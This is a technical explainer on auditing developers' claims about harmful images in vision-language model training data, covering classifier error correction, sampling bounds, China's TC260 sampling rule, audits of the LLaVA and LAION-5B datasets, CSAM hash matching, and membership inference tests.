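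Xu, Pan and colleagues kept an image in SafeVision's main dataset only if four VLMs all agreed that it belonged to its category. This rule removes many bad labels, but it also removes the images that models find hard. Two of the four VLMs were InternVL2.5 models, the family from which SafeVision was trained. SafeVision classified 92.0 percent of this dataset's test images correctly, but only 71.4 percent of the images in UnsafeBench, which people had labelled. One possible reason for the drop is that SafeVision shares weaknesses with the VLMs that checked its data, but the two datasets also use different categories. SafeVision scored 91.3 percent on another set that its developers labelled by hand.

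A developer can reduce the risk of shared errors by using a checking model from a different company, but only people can reveal the errors that both models still share. They need to look at a random sample that includes images the labelling model passed, because those include the harmful images it missed.

### One accuracy figure for each category

An overall accuracy figure can hide a labeller's poor performance on a particular category. The table shows results for SafeVision, HarmFormer and SafeGuard-VL, a newer image classifier by Piao and colleagues. The first column gives the share of each category's images that SafeVision labelled correctly, with the number of test images in brackets. The other two give F1 scores as percentages, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

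| Category | SafeVision, share found | SafeGuard-VL, F1 | HarmFormer, F1 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57% (72) | 50.6 | 51, with violence |
| Violence | 89% (118) | 70.5 | 51, with hate |
| Sexual content | 73% (86) | 89.0 | 91 |
| Self-harm | 80% (15) | 55.2 | 88 |
| Crime | 71% (31) | 62.0 | 76 |
| Weapons and drugs | 93% (1,155) | – | – |
| Animal cruelty | 100% (26) | – | – |

Hate is the worst category for all three, as it was for GPT-4V when Qu and colleagues tested it in 2024. GPT-4V's F1 was 42 percent for hate and 85 percent for sexual content. Nudity is usually visible, but recognizing hate can require knowing what a symbol means and why someone posted it.

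Readers can't see this in SafeVision's overall score of 92.0 percent, because safe images and images of weapons or drugs make up 82 percent of the test set. The self-harm result comes from only 15 images, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 93 percent. SafeVision may have put some of the hateful images it missed into another harmful category, and a filter that deleted images in every harmful category would still have removed those. Across all categories, SafeVision labelled about 11 percent of harmful images as safe.

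For a developer that filters specifically for hate, though, the relevant figure is 57 percent. If a labeller with that detection rate correctly flagged 100,000 hateful images and the developer deleted them all, about 75,000 other hateful images would remain in the training data.

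## Checking the claim when the dataset is public

An auditor who has the training data can count harmful images directly, and the calculations are simple. Most of the difficulty comes from images that have disappeared since the developer downloaded them, and from classifiers that produce more false positives than there are harmful images in the dataset.

### Getting the right images

If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an auditor has to download the pictures again, and will find that some links are dead and some pictures have changed. The auditor can detect the changed pictures if the dataset's makers stored a hash of every image, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large web datasets, did this in early 2023 to stop people from inserting false samples into its LAION-5B collection (LAION, 2024). A different hash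 means the file has changed, but the change may be trivial, because recompressing a photograph also alters its hash.

It is best to report unchanged, changed and missing images separately. Suppose an auditor samples 10,000 links and gets 8,500 unchanged images, of which 85 (1 percent) are harmful. If none of the other 1,500 originals was harmful, the prevalence in the whole sample was 0.85 percent, and if all of them were, it was 15.85 percent. The true figure is probably much closer to the low end, but missing images aren't a random selection, because websites take down illegal and abusive pictures. An audit done years later will therefore tend to find a cleaner dataset than the one the model was trained on.

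The auditor also needs the list as it stood after the developer's own filtering, and a record of how often the developer used each source. Suppose a dataset has 10 million images from one source, 5 percent of them harmful, and 90 million from another, 1 percent of them harmful. The prevalence is 1.4 percent. If the developer showed the model the first source four times and the second once, about 2.2 percent of the images the model saw in training were harmful. Both figures are correct, so an audit has to state which one it gives. (Whether the developer really trained on the published copy is a separate question, which outsiders can't settle without its cooperation.)

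### A random sample and a targeted one

Prevalence estimates require a random sample. Datasets often come as thousands of files grouped by source, so the first 10,000 images may all be from the same few websites. The auditor should number every item, pick items with a random number generator, and publish the generator's starting value so others can draw the same sample.

The number of images checked limits what an audit can show. If a share p of the dataset is harmful, the chance that 4,000 random images are all harmless is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.00075, or 3/4,000. An auditor who finds no harmful images in such a sample can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the prevalence is below about 0.075 percent. In a dataset of a billion images, up to about 750,000 could still be harmful.

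The same shortcut, three divided by the sample size, works for any large random sample that contains no examples of the category. To show that a category is rarer than one in a million, people would have to check 3 million random images and find none. At five seconds per image, that is about two years of full-time work for one person.

A targeted sample is much better at finding rare material. The auditor can search captions for slurs, pick links from adult websites, as the auditors of CommonPool did, or look at images that resemble known harmful ones. Finding one harmful image is enough to disprove a claim that the dataset has none. But the number found is only a minimum, and it can't be scaled up to the whole dataset because the auditor looked where harmful images were most likely to be.

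### From flags to an estimate

A classifier can check far more images than people can, but the share it flags needs the same correction for misses and false alarms as an AI judge's count. If the true prevalence is p, then:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3 percent of a random sample, the estimated true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01/0.88, which is about 1.1 percent. Nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

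The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, every flag could be a false alarm and the estimate would be zero, while at 0.99 the estimate would be 2.2 percent. If the auditor measured the specificity on 1,000 harmless images, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the estimate could be anywhere between 0.15 and 2.1 percent. Error rates from a classifier's own paper are even riskier to use because they come from different images, and SafeVision did much worse on a second test set.

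A safer method is to have people relabel some of the sampled images, including some that the classifier passed. Suppose the classifier checks 100,000 random images and flags 3,000. The auditor mixes 500 of the flagged images with 2,000 of the passed ones, and people label them without knowing which ones were flagged. They find 170 harmful images among the flagged ones and 2 among the passed ones.

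| | Share of all images | Harmful when relabelled | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3% | 170 of 500 (34%) | 1.02% |
| Passed | 97% | 2 of 2,000 (0.1%) | 0.10% |

The estimate is again about 1.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.4 percent. If people had instead checked 2,500 randomly chosen images, the interval would have been about 0.8 to 1.6 percent, nearly twice as wide. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two harmful images that the classifier missed. An auditor with more time should therefore check more of the images it passed, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

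The interval still excludes mistakes by the people who relabel, so the audit should report their agreement too.

### Rare categories

When a category is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. The table shows the results for a million images, assuming 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, which would be very good for most of the harm categories covered earlier.

| Prevalence | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Flags that are correct |
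|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one image in 10,000 is harmful, a developer that reported every flag as a harmful image would overstate the prevalence about a hundredfold. The correction formula doesn't help much, because even a small error in the specificity can be larger than the prevalence being estimated. The formula gives a negative prevalence when the classifier flags fewer images than its assumed false alarm rate predicts. An auditor who gets a negative result should report an interval that starts at zero, since the result doesn't show that the category is absent.

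The classifier is still useful for finding examples. About one in 10,000 randomly chosen images would be harmful, compared with about 94 in 10,000 flagged images. People can check the flagged images and count the harmful ones, which gives a sound basis for estimating how many the classifier caught. Finding out how many it missed requires checking a very large number of the images it passed.

### China's rule of 4,000

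China has made a sampling audit an official test. SAC/TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, which applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The document's successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654.

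| | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sample checked by hand | At least 4,000 items from all the training data | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Share that must pass | 96% | 96% |
| Sample checked by keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 10% of each type |
| Share that must pass | 98% | 98% |
| Status of the sampling method | Requirement | Reference method in an appendix |

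An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The 2025 version is much better for VLMs because the 2024 rule could leave too few images in the sample. If only 2 percent of a company's training items were images, a sample of 4,000 would include about 80 of them. Even if all 80 passed, nearly 4 percent of the company's images could still contain a listed risk. However, the 2025 version places the sampling method in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text requires companies to filter all their training data and to reject any source, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

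A pass is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Up to 160 of the 4,000 sampled items can fail, so a dataset of a billion images could have 40 million bad ones and still be expected to meet the limit. With exactly 160 failures, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 3.4 to 4.7 percent. A dataset with a true rate of 4.5 percent would pass about 7 percent of the time. The sampling clauses don't limit how many samples a company may draw, and a company that drew ten from that dataset and reported the best would have about an even chance of passing.

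The automated check has a different weakness, which is that neither document sets a minimum accuracy for the classifier. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless items would flag about 2 percent of a perfectly clean dataset, which is already the limit. A classifier that misses half of all harmful items but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones would flag under 1.9 percent of a dataset in which 3.5 percent of the items are harmful, so that dataset would pass. A company using this test therefore has a reason to prefer a classifier that misses many harmful items.

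The pass rate also combines very different problems. The 31 risks include nine kinds of discrimination, inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, revealing trade secrets, and content that is too unreliable to help the user. Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography counts as a single risk. A company could meet the 96 percent minimum with a dataset that is nearly 4 percent pornography, or fail because of copyright infringement alone. Readers therefore can't tell from the pass rate how many sexual images a VLM learned from.

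The public may not see even that number. Under the 2024 SAC/TC260 document, a company can assess itself or hire someone else. If it assesses itself, at least three responsible managers sign the report (fewer if one person holds two of the roles), and the company submits it when registering its service with the authorities. The document does not require the company to publish the report. The transparency clause in the 2025 standard requires companies to tell users about a service's limitations, its models and the personal information it collects, but not about the results of data checks.

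The rule could still be valuable to outsiders if it required developers to publish the number of failures under each risk. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both documents. If Alibaba used the 2025 method on the data behind its VLMs, it already has at least 4,000 images that people have checked against a written list. Publishing the counts would take almost no extra work and would be more informative than anything in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

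### Two audits of LLaVA's data

LLaVA is an early and widely copied family of open VLMs with public training data. The dataset used to connect its vision encoder to its language model has 558,000 captioned images, few enough to run a classifier on every one. Such an audit has no sampling error, but the classifier can still mislabel images.

Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, ran LlavaGuard on all the images, and it flagged 7,600. They gave its written verdicts to Command R+, a Cohere language model, which kept 7,111 of the flags. A separate text classifier, Toxic-BERT, flagged 892 captions. The two lists shared 472 image-text pairs, so the researchers removed 7,531 pairs in total, or 1.3 percent of the dataset, and released the rest as a cleaned version.

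The 1.3 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate of the prevalence of toxic content, because Kanjula and colleagues didn't measure any error rates on this data. They suggest checking the accuracy of the result as future work. Classification errors could change the estimate substantially. LlavaGuard flagged 1.36 percent of the images. If its sensitivity here was 90 percent and its specificity 98.7 percent, only about 390 of the 558,000 images were harmful and nearly all the flags were mistakes. If its sensitivity was 70 percent and its specificity 99.9 percent, about 10,000 were harmful and the cleaned version still has thousands of them.

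The second step couldn't have fixed this. Command R+ received only LlavaGuard's text about each flagged image, so it could reject a verdict that made no sense but couldn't detect that LlavaGuard had described the image incorrectly. It also couldn't find images that LlavaGuard had failed to flag. Because the original data is public, two people could settle the question in a few days by relabelling 500 of the removed pairs and several thousand of the others.

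In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Swetha and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to search the same dataset for captions that mention a person's race, age, gender, eye colour or weight. They did the same for LLaVA's fine-tuning data, which consists of questions and answers about images.

| Trait | Captions (558,000 pairs) | Fine-tuning questions | Fine-tuning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 27,300 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
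| Age | 7,600 | 21,000 | 26,300 |
| Race | 400 | 5,300 | 5,500 |
| Eye colour | 82 | 176 | 150 |
| Weight | 79 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Most of these mentions are not harmful in the ordinary sense. A caption about "a woman in a red coat" would count as a mention. The faces also stay in the images, whatever the captions contain. Still, the table gives a separate count for each category and each stage of training, which many developers leave out.

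GPT-4o flagged only 400 of the 558,000 captions for race, so it can't have raised more than 400 false alarms, and its specificity for race must have been at least 99.9 percent. That doesn't limit the number of captions it missed. Kim and colleagues mention manual verification but give no error rates for the labelling. Such rates matter because AI judges can disagree widely. In another part of the study, Kim and colleagues asked VLMs about the weight of people in photographs and had two AI models judge whether each VLM refused to answer. For one version of InternVL, GPT-4 counted no refusals, while Gemini 2.0 Flash counted refusals to 95.9 percent of the questions.

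The researchers replaced mentions of personal traits with neutral words, turned direct questions about these traits into examples of refusing, and trained new models on the result. In their main test, which GPT-4 scored, the original 7B model answered every direct question and the new one refused every time. The refusal examples probably explain most of that change. But the new model also mentioned personal traits much less often when asked only to describe a picture, which suggests that cleaning the captions and answers helped too.

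### What happened with LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5 billion links to images with their captions. It is best known for being used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, but researchers have also trained vision encoders on it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), Thiel reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse through the dataset's links.

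The search was targeted and, according to 404 Media, began with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. Thiel used Microsoft's PhotoDNA tool to compare those images with databases of known CSAM, and looked for new material with classifiers and by searching for images similar to the known ones. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers didn't view any abuse images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

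The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. The 1,008 cases are therefore a minimum, and the researchers called the number a likely "significant undercount".

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian centre supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material, which LAION compared with the hashes it had stored in 2023. Using the matches and a list from Thiel, LAION removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It also removed tens of millions of other entries that its classifier had marked as probably sexual. These hide the illegal links,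 so nobody can use the difference between the old and new versions as a directory of abuse images. Anyone with an old copy can still delete everything that is missing from the new one.

LAION describes the cleaned dataset as free of links to suspected CSAM known to its partners as of July 2024. This is a good content claim because it names the lists and the date. LAION also calls 2,236 an upper bound and uses it to reject estimates of many thousands, but the bound covers only exact copies of images on those lists.

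LAION's figures show how much exact matching can miss. The two child protection organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches. At least 1,089, nearly half of the total, came only from Thiel's list of 3,114 hashes, which he built with more flexible methods. Without his earlier audit, LAION would have left those links in the dataset.

Removing links doesn't change models already trained. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. Runway took an older version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face that week.

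A similar discovery followed in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that developers use to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that it contains nearly 680 images of known or suspected abuse and other harmful images of minors, about one in every thousand. The dataset had been available since 2019. Of 50 academic projects the centre reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used a classifier trained on it. A developer could therefore have unknowingly relied on illegal images to filter its data for sexual content.

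### Checking for CSAM

An ordinary audit ends with people looking at images, which most auditors are not allowed to do with CSAM. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that each viewing also harms the victims again. Even downloading the images from a list of links can amount to possession. An auditor should therefore arrange the CSAM check before downloading anything, and certainly before anyone relabels sexual images by hand.

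Auditors usually use hash matching through an authorised organisation, such as NCMEC, the IWF or the Canadian centre. The auditor either gets access to a list of hashes or has the organisation do the comparison. Software checks each file without displaying it, and the organisation's staff then confirm the matches. If the dataset's makers stored hashes when they collected the images, as LAION did, the auditor doesn't need to download the images.

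Exact hashes, such as MD5, change completely if someone crops, resizes or recompresses an image. Perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA's, stay similar after small changes, so they detect altered copies. Neither type can detect an image that no organisation has recorded. That gap is growing, since the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Classifiers can search for previously unknown CSAM, but until recently only a few existed and their makers published little about their accuracy. In November 2026, OpenAI released one with a model card that includes test results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's older tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. At one company that tried it, reviewers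 confirmed that 72 percent of its high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM.

That 72 percent wouldn't carry over to a web dataset, where such images are probably far rarer. At the rate implied by the 1,008 validated cases, LAION-5B would have one abusive image in every 5.8 million. Even a classifier with 99.99 percent specificity would then raise about 580,000 false alarms, and authorised reviewers would have to check them all to find about 1,000 real cases. The true prevalence is probably higher, but it would have to be several hundred times higher for even half of the flags to be correct.

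Most independent auditors couldn't use the tool on their own. OpenAI gives access only to organisations it has approved, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST offers free software for both. Being allowed to use a classifier also doesn't entitle an auditor to keep or open the images it finds. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can generate abuse images, but an auditor shouldn't treat this as permission to look through training data, because the proposal concerns what models produce. Anyone planning such an audit needs legal advice for each country where the staff and servers are.

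Within these limits, a developer can still make a claim that others can check. The developer of Lantern-VL, the invented model, could write: "On 1 October 2026 we compared PhotoDNA and MD5 hashes of all 400 million crawled images with the IWF's current lists. We found 31 matches, reported them and deleted the files without opening them." The IWF could confirm or deny this without showing anyone a picture. The statement covers only images on the lists that day, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison as the lists grow.

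## Checking the claim when only the weights are public

A VLM's weights contain no list of the images in its training data, and have little room for one. An encoder with 400 million parameters trained on 10 billion images has one parameter for every 25 images. Someone who has only the weights can't sample the data and count what it contains. They can look for traces that particular images left in the model, or test what the model can do and try to work out why.

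Weights still give a checker more access to the model than a chatbot on a company's website, which usually returns only text. The checker can read the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, inspect the features the vision encoder computes for an image, and run the model as often as they like.

### How a membership test works

Membership inference relies on models often being slightly more confident about items from their training data than about new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test for classifiers, including some built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

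Suppose a checker suspects that the developer of Lantern-VL, the invented model, trained it on pictures from a certain adult website, despite claiming to have removed sexual images. The test has five steps:

1. Collect the suspect images, for example several hundred pictures that the website posted before the developer trained the model.
2. Collect comparison images that the developer certainly didn't use, such as pictures that the website posted after the model's release.
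3. Compute a score for every image. A simple one is perplexity. The checker asks the model to describe the image and records the probability p of each of the n tokens in the description. Perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p). For a three-token description with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, it is about 1.84, and if the model were certain of every token, it would be 1. A low perplexity counts as evidence that the image was in the training data.
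4. Set a threshold that very few comparison images pass, such as 1 percent of them. This takes a lot of images. If 3 out of 300 pass, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9 percent.
5. Report the true-positive rate at that threshold, meaning the share of real training images that the test flags. The checker needs some known training images for this, perhaps from a public dataset that the developer names.

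Other scores make more use of the weights. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that measures how much the features from the model's vision part change when an image is corrupted. This works because training images and new images differ in their sensitivity to corruption.

Many papers report the AUC instead of a true-positive rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A test can have a high AUC and still be poor evidence about any one image. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.821 for a test of how closely a model's description matches the image. The test's threshold is the average score of images known to be new. Roughly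 half of all new images will score above that average, so the test would wrongly flag them as training images.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the developer used 1 percent of the suspect images, and the test flags 10 percent of the images the developer used and 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 suspect images, the developer used 1,000, and the test flags 100 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 99,000. A flagged image therefore has only about a 9 percent chance of having been in the training data:

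(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The chance that a flagged image was used in training depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the checker had good reason to think that the developer used half of the images, a flag would raise the chance from 50 to 91 percent. When the starting estimate is 1 percent, the checker learns almost nothing from an image that isn't flagged, because the chance falls only to 0.9 percent.

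### Testing sets of images

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, developed a test that works on whole sets of samples. They applied it only to the fine-tuning data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another early open VLM. They did the training themselves on a random part of the data and kept the rest for comparison, so the two groups differed only by chance. LLaVA's data had 158,000 samples, but MiniGPT-4's had only 3,500, so the researchers made about 10,500 more by the same procedure.

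They first tested single samples by giving LLaVA each sample's image and question and measuring how similar its answer was to the one in the dataset. With 1,000 training samples and 1,000 new ones, the AUC was 0.567, barely better than chance.

Two changes made the test much stronger. The first was to judge a set of samples together, assuming that the developer used either all of them or none. The second was to vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. As the temperature rises, answers to training questions get worse faster than answers to new ones. In the researchers' illustration, the probability of the correct token falls from 0.93 to 0.17 for a training sample, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for a new one.

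The version that assumes the most knowledge works as follows:

1. The checker trains a "shadow" model, a stand-in for the real one, on part of a similar dataset.
2. The checker draws thousands of sets from the data, some that the shadow model was trained on and some that it wasn't, and queries the shadow model about them at up to 16 temperatures.
3. For each set and temperature, the checker records the average and the variance of the similarity scores.
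4. A small classifier learns to tell the two kinds of set apart from these numbers.
5. The checker queries the real model about the suspect set and gives the results to the classifier.

For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, this was right more than 80 percent of the time with sets of 5 samples and about 90 percent of the time with sets of 10. MiniGPT-4 needed larger sets, with 88.5 percent accuracy for sets of 40 and 99.3 percent for sets of 200. Fine-tuning changes only MiniGPT-4's connector, not its language model, so fewer of its weights can carry traces of the data.

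A simpler version needs no shadow model. The checker compares the suspect set with a set of new samples, using a standard z-test:

z = (suspect average − comparison average) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 for 100 suspect samples and 0.58 for 100 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. Then z is about 1.9, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. With only 10 samples in each group, the same gap would arise by chance 28 percent of the time.

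These are good results from a fair experiment, but they can't easily be applied to a claim about harmful images. Most versions of the test require the questions and answers from the training data, which an outsider rarely has. One version needs only the images, and measures how similar the model's repeated descriptions of an image are. More importantly, a claim to have filtered web images is mainly about pretraining, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation for weak results on VLMs: developers train them on very large datasets for only a few passes, so each item leaves little trace.

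### When the comparison images give the answer away

Hu and colleagues could split their data at random because they trained the models. Someone who has only the public weights has to find comparison images elsewhere, and these may differ from the suspect images in age, subject or style. The test can then separate the two groups by those differences, even if it detects nothing about the training data.

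*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in VL-MIA, a widely used benchmark. In one half of the benchmark, the training images are Flickr photographs from COCO, which dates from before 2014, and the new images are Flickr photographs from 2024 or later. The researchers trained a small image classifier on 300 of these images and tested it on the other 300. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.991 without using the output of any VLM.

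They then built two sets with no difference to detect, one in which all the images had been in the training data and one in which none had. The table shows results for MaxRényi, a test based on how uncertain LLaVA-1.5's prediction of each token is.

| Images compared | Classifier that sees only the images (AUC) | MaxRényi on LLaVA-1.5 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images from before 2014, new images from 2024 or later | 0.991 | 0.666 |
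| Two groups of training images from different sources | 0.973 | 0.848 |
| Two groups of new images from different sources | 0.996 | 0.799 |
| Training and new images from a random split of COCO | 0.490 | 0.515 |

The membership test scored higher on data with no membership to detect than on the benchmark itself. When the researchers used COCO's own random split, which removes the difference in style, no test on any of four VLM families reached an AUC of 0.60. Access to the weights didn't help much either, as classifiers trained on the models' internal features mostly stayed below 0.65.

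Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight published test sets and beat the best reported membership test on every one without using a model. One of these sets, LAION-MI, consists of captioned images, and its makers had tried hard to match the training items with the non-training items. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best membership test found 2.5 percent of the training items, while a simple search for telltale words and characters in the captions found 8.9 percent.

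In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a fairer benchmark. They trained a VLM, including its vision encoder, entirely on public data, so they knew which images they had used at each of three stages. For each stage they chose 1,000 training images and 1,000 similar new ones. Ten variants of existing tests had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The lowest figure is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance with 2,000 images, so a small difference between the image sources probably remained.

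The best true-positive rate in any of their experiments was 7.8 percent, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A positive result from that test would raise an image's chance of having been in the training data from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, far below the 9 percent in the worked example.

Researchers still use the flawed VL-MIA benchmark. Li and colleagues' AUC of 0.821 comes from its Flickr half. *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) pastes a small distracting picture into an image and measures how much the model's description changes. Its best-known result also comes from the Flickr half, where its average AUC was 0.675 for single images and 0.989 for sets of 30. In the other half, where the new images are AI-generated pictures of the same subjects as the training images, those figures fell to 0.551 and 0.753. Both methods may detect some real traces of training, but these results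 can't show how much.

Larger sets don't solve this problem and can make it worse. If the gap between 0.62 and 0.58 in the earlier example came entirely from the age of the photographs, a test with 1,000 samples in each group would still put the odds of a chance result at about one in a billion. It would be wrong to conclude from this real difference that the developer used the images.

Miyamoto and colleagues recommend first training a classifier on the images alone, and choosing new comparison images if it can tell the groups apart. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes another precaution for models that work with tables, which is to repeat the whole test on a model that was certainly not trained on the suspect data and count only the extra accuracy on the real target. For VLMs, such a model may be hard to find because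 so many share the same public datasets and encoders.

### Can a test prove that a developer used an image?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that even careful matching isn't enough. To accuse a developer fairly, a checker has to know how often the test would flag this image if the developer had trained the same model without it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without the image, which is far too expensive and requires the rest of the training data. Checkers usually count how often the test flags other images instead, but that rate can differ from the rate for this image. For example, a model may describe an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower very confidently even if that photograph wasn't in its training data.

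Earlier work on other models supports this concern. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that weren't in the training data but closely resemble one that was. They concluded that a test can point to a group of similar items but can't reliably identify which one the developer used.

Choosing comparison images from just after the data cutoff helps only a little. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, so a checker could compare a website's images from that month with its images from February. But if Google had last copied the website in 2023, the test would find nothing, even if the training data included thousands of the website's older images.

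The argument is convincing for a court case or a public accusation. An auditor deciding which datasets to ask a developer about needs much less certainty, so a well-matched test could still be useful.

#### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues describe a method that limits false positives. Before publishing a page, its owner makes a list of N meaningless codes, picks one at random and hides it in the page. After the model's release, a checker ranks all the codes by how well the model predicts them, for instance by perplexity. If the published code is among the top k, the developer probably trained on the page. The false-positive rate is at most k/N.

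If the developer didn't use the page, the model can't depend on which code the owner picked. The owner was equally likely to pick any code, and only k of them can be in the top k. With 1,000 codes and a top-10 rule, the chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 1 percent, whatever the model is like. This holds only if the owner picks the code at random and the code is so meaningless that nobody copies it to other websites.

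The owner of a legal adult website could test a developer's claim to have excluded such sites by planting marker codes on the site. The codes have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so it is too late to test Qwen3-VL this way. A code in a caption would disappear if the developer had another model rewrite the captions, as the Qwen team did. A code printed in a picture might survive, but the developer's filters might remove the picture for other reasons. A code in the page's text would show only that the developer used the text, since the developer may have deleted the pictures.

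Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks in text and long word-for-word copies as sound evidence. A VLM answers in text, so it could reproduce a distinctive caption but not the image itself.

#### Tests over whole datasets

Another reply is that a dataset leaves a stronger trace than a single image. Zhu and colleagues found that averaging scores over sets of up to 100 images greatly improved their results on LLaVA-OneVision. However, they drew the sets repeatedly from small pools of images, so chance differences between the pools could affect the results. If two pools of 300 images differed only by chance, a typical gap would give an AUC of about 0.72 for sets of 100, or 0.28 if the gap ran the other way.

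They also found that tests worked better after repeated fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for 10 passes over a small dataset, single-image AUCs rose to between 0.61 and 0.65. With the true training text, AUCs reached 0.75 to 0.79 after three passes. Dataset tests are therefore most promising for small collections that a developer used several times, and least promising for a web crawl used once.

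Zhang and colleagues object to one kind of dataset test, which compares a published work with its author's unpublished drafts. The final version is usually better written, and other people write about it once it is published. A model trained without any of the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a name the author considered and rejected, because reviews, articles and fan pages use the published name. The same could happen with a famous photograph that appears in thousands of memes.

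### What a model's skills reveal

A behavioural probe tests a model on a harm category rather than on particular images. The checker shows the model pictures from the category, or asks questions about it, and measures how accurately it responds. Even if a VLM can identify dozens of obscure hate symbols, its training data may not have been full of hateful images.

The skill could have come from several other places. The language model may have read encyclopedia articles that describe the symbols. The vision encoder may have come from another company that trained it on such images. The skill could also be a result of safety work, if the developer used labelled examples to teach the model to refuse hateful requests. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from a lawsuit in which authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, which a model could learn to do from Wikipedia.

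Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer trained on hateful memes. A model trained on them would pass the probe 90 percent of the time, and one trained without them would pass 80 percent. A pass then raises the checker's estimate only from 50 to 53 percent.

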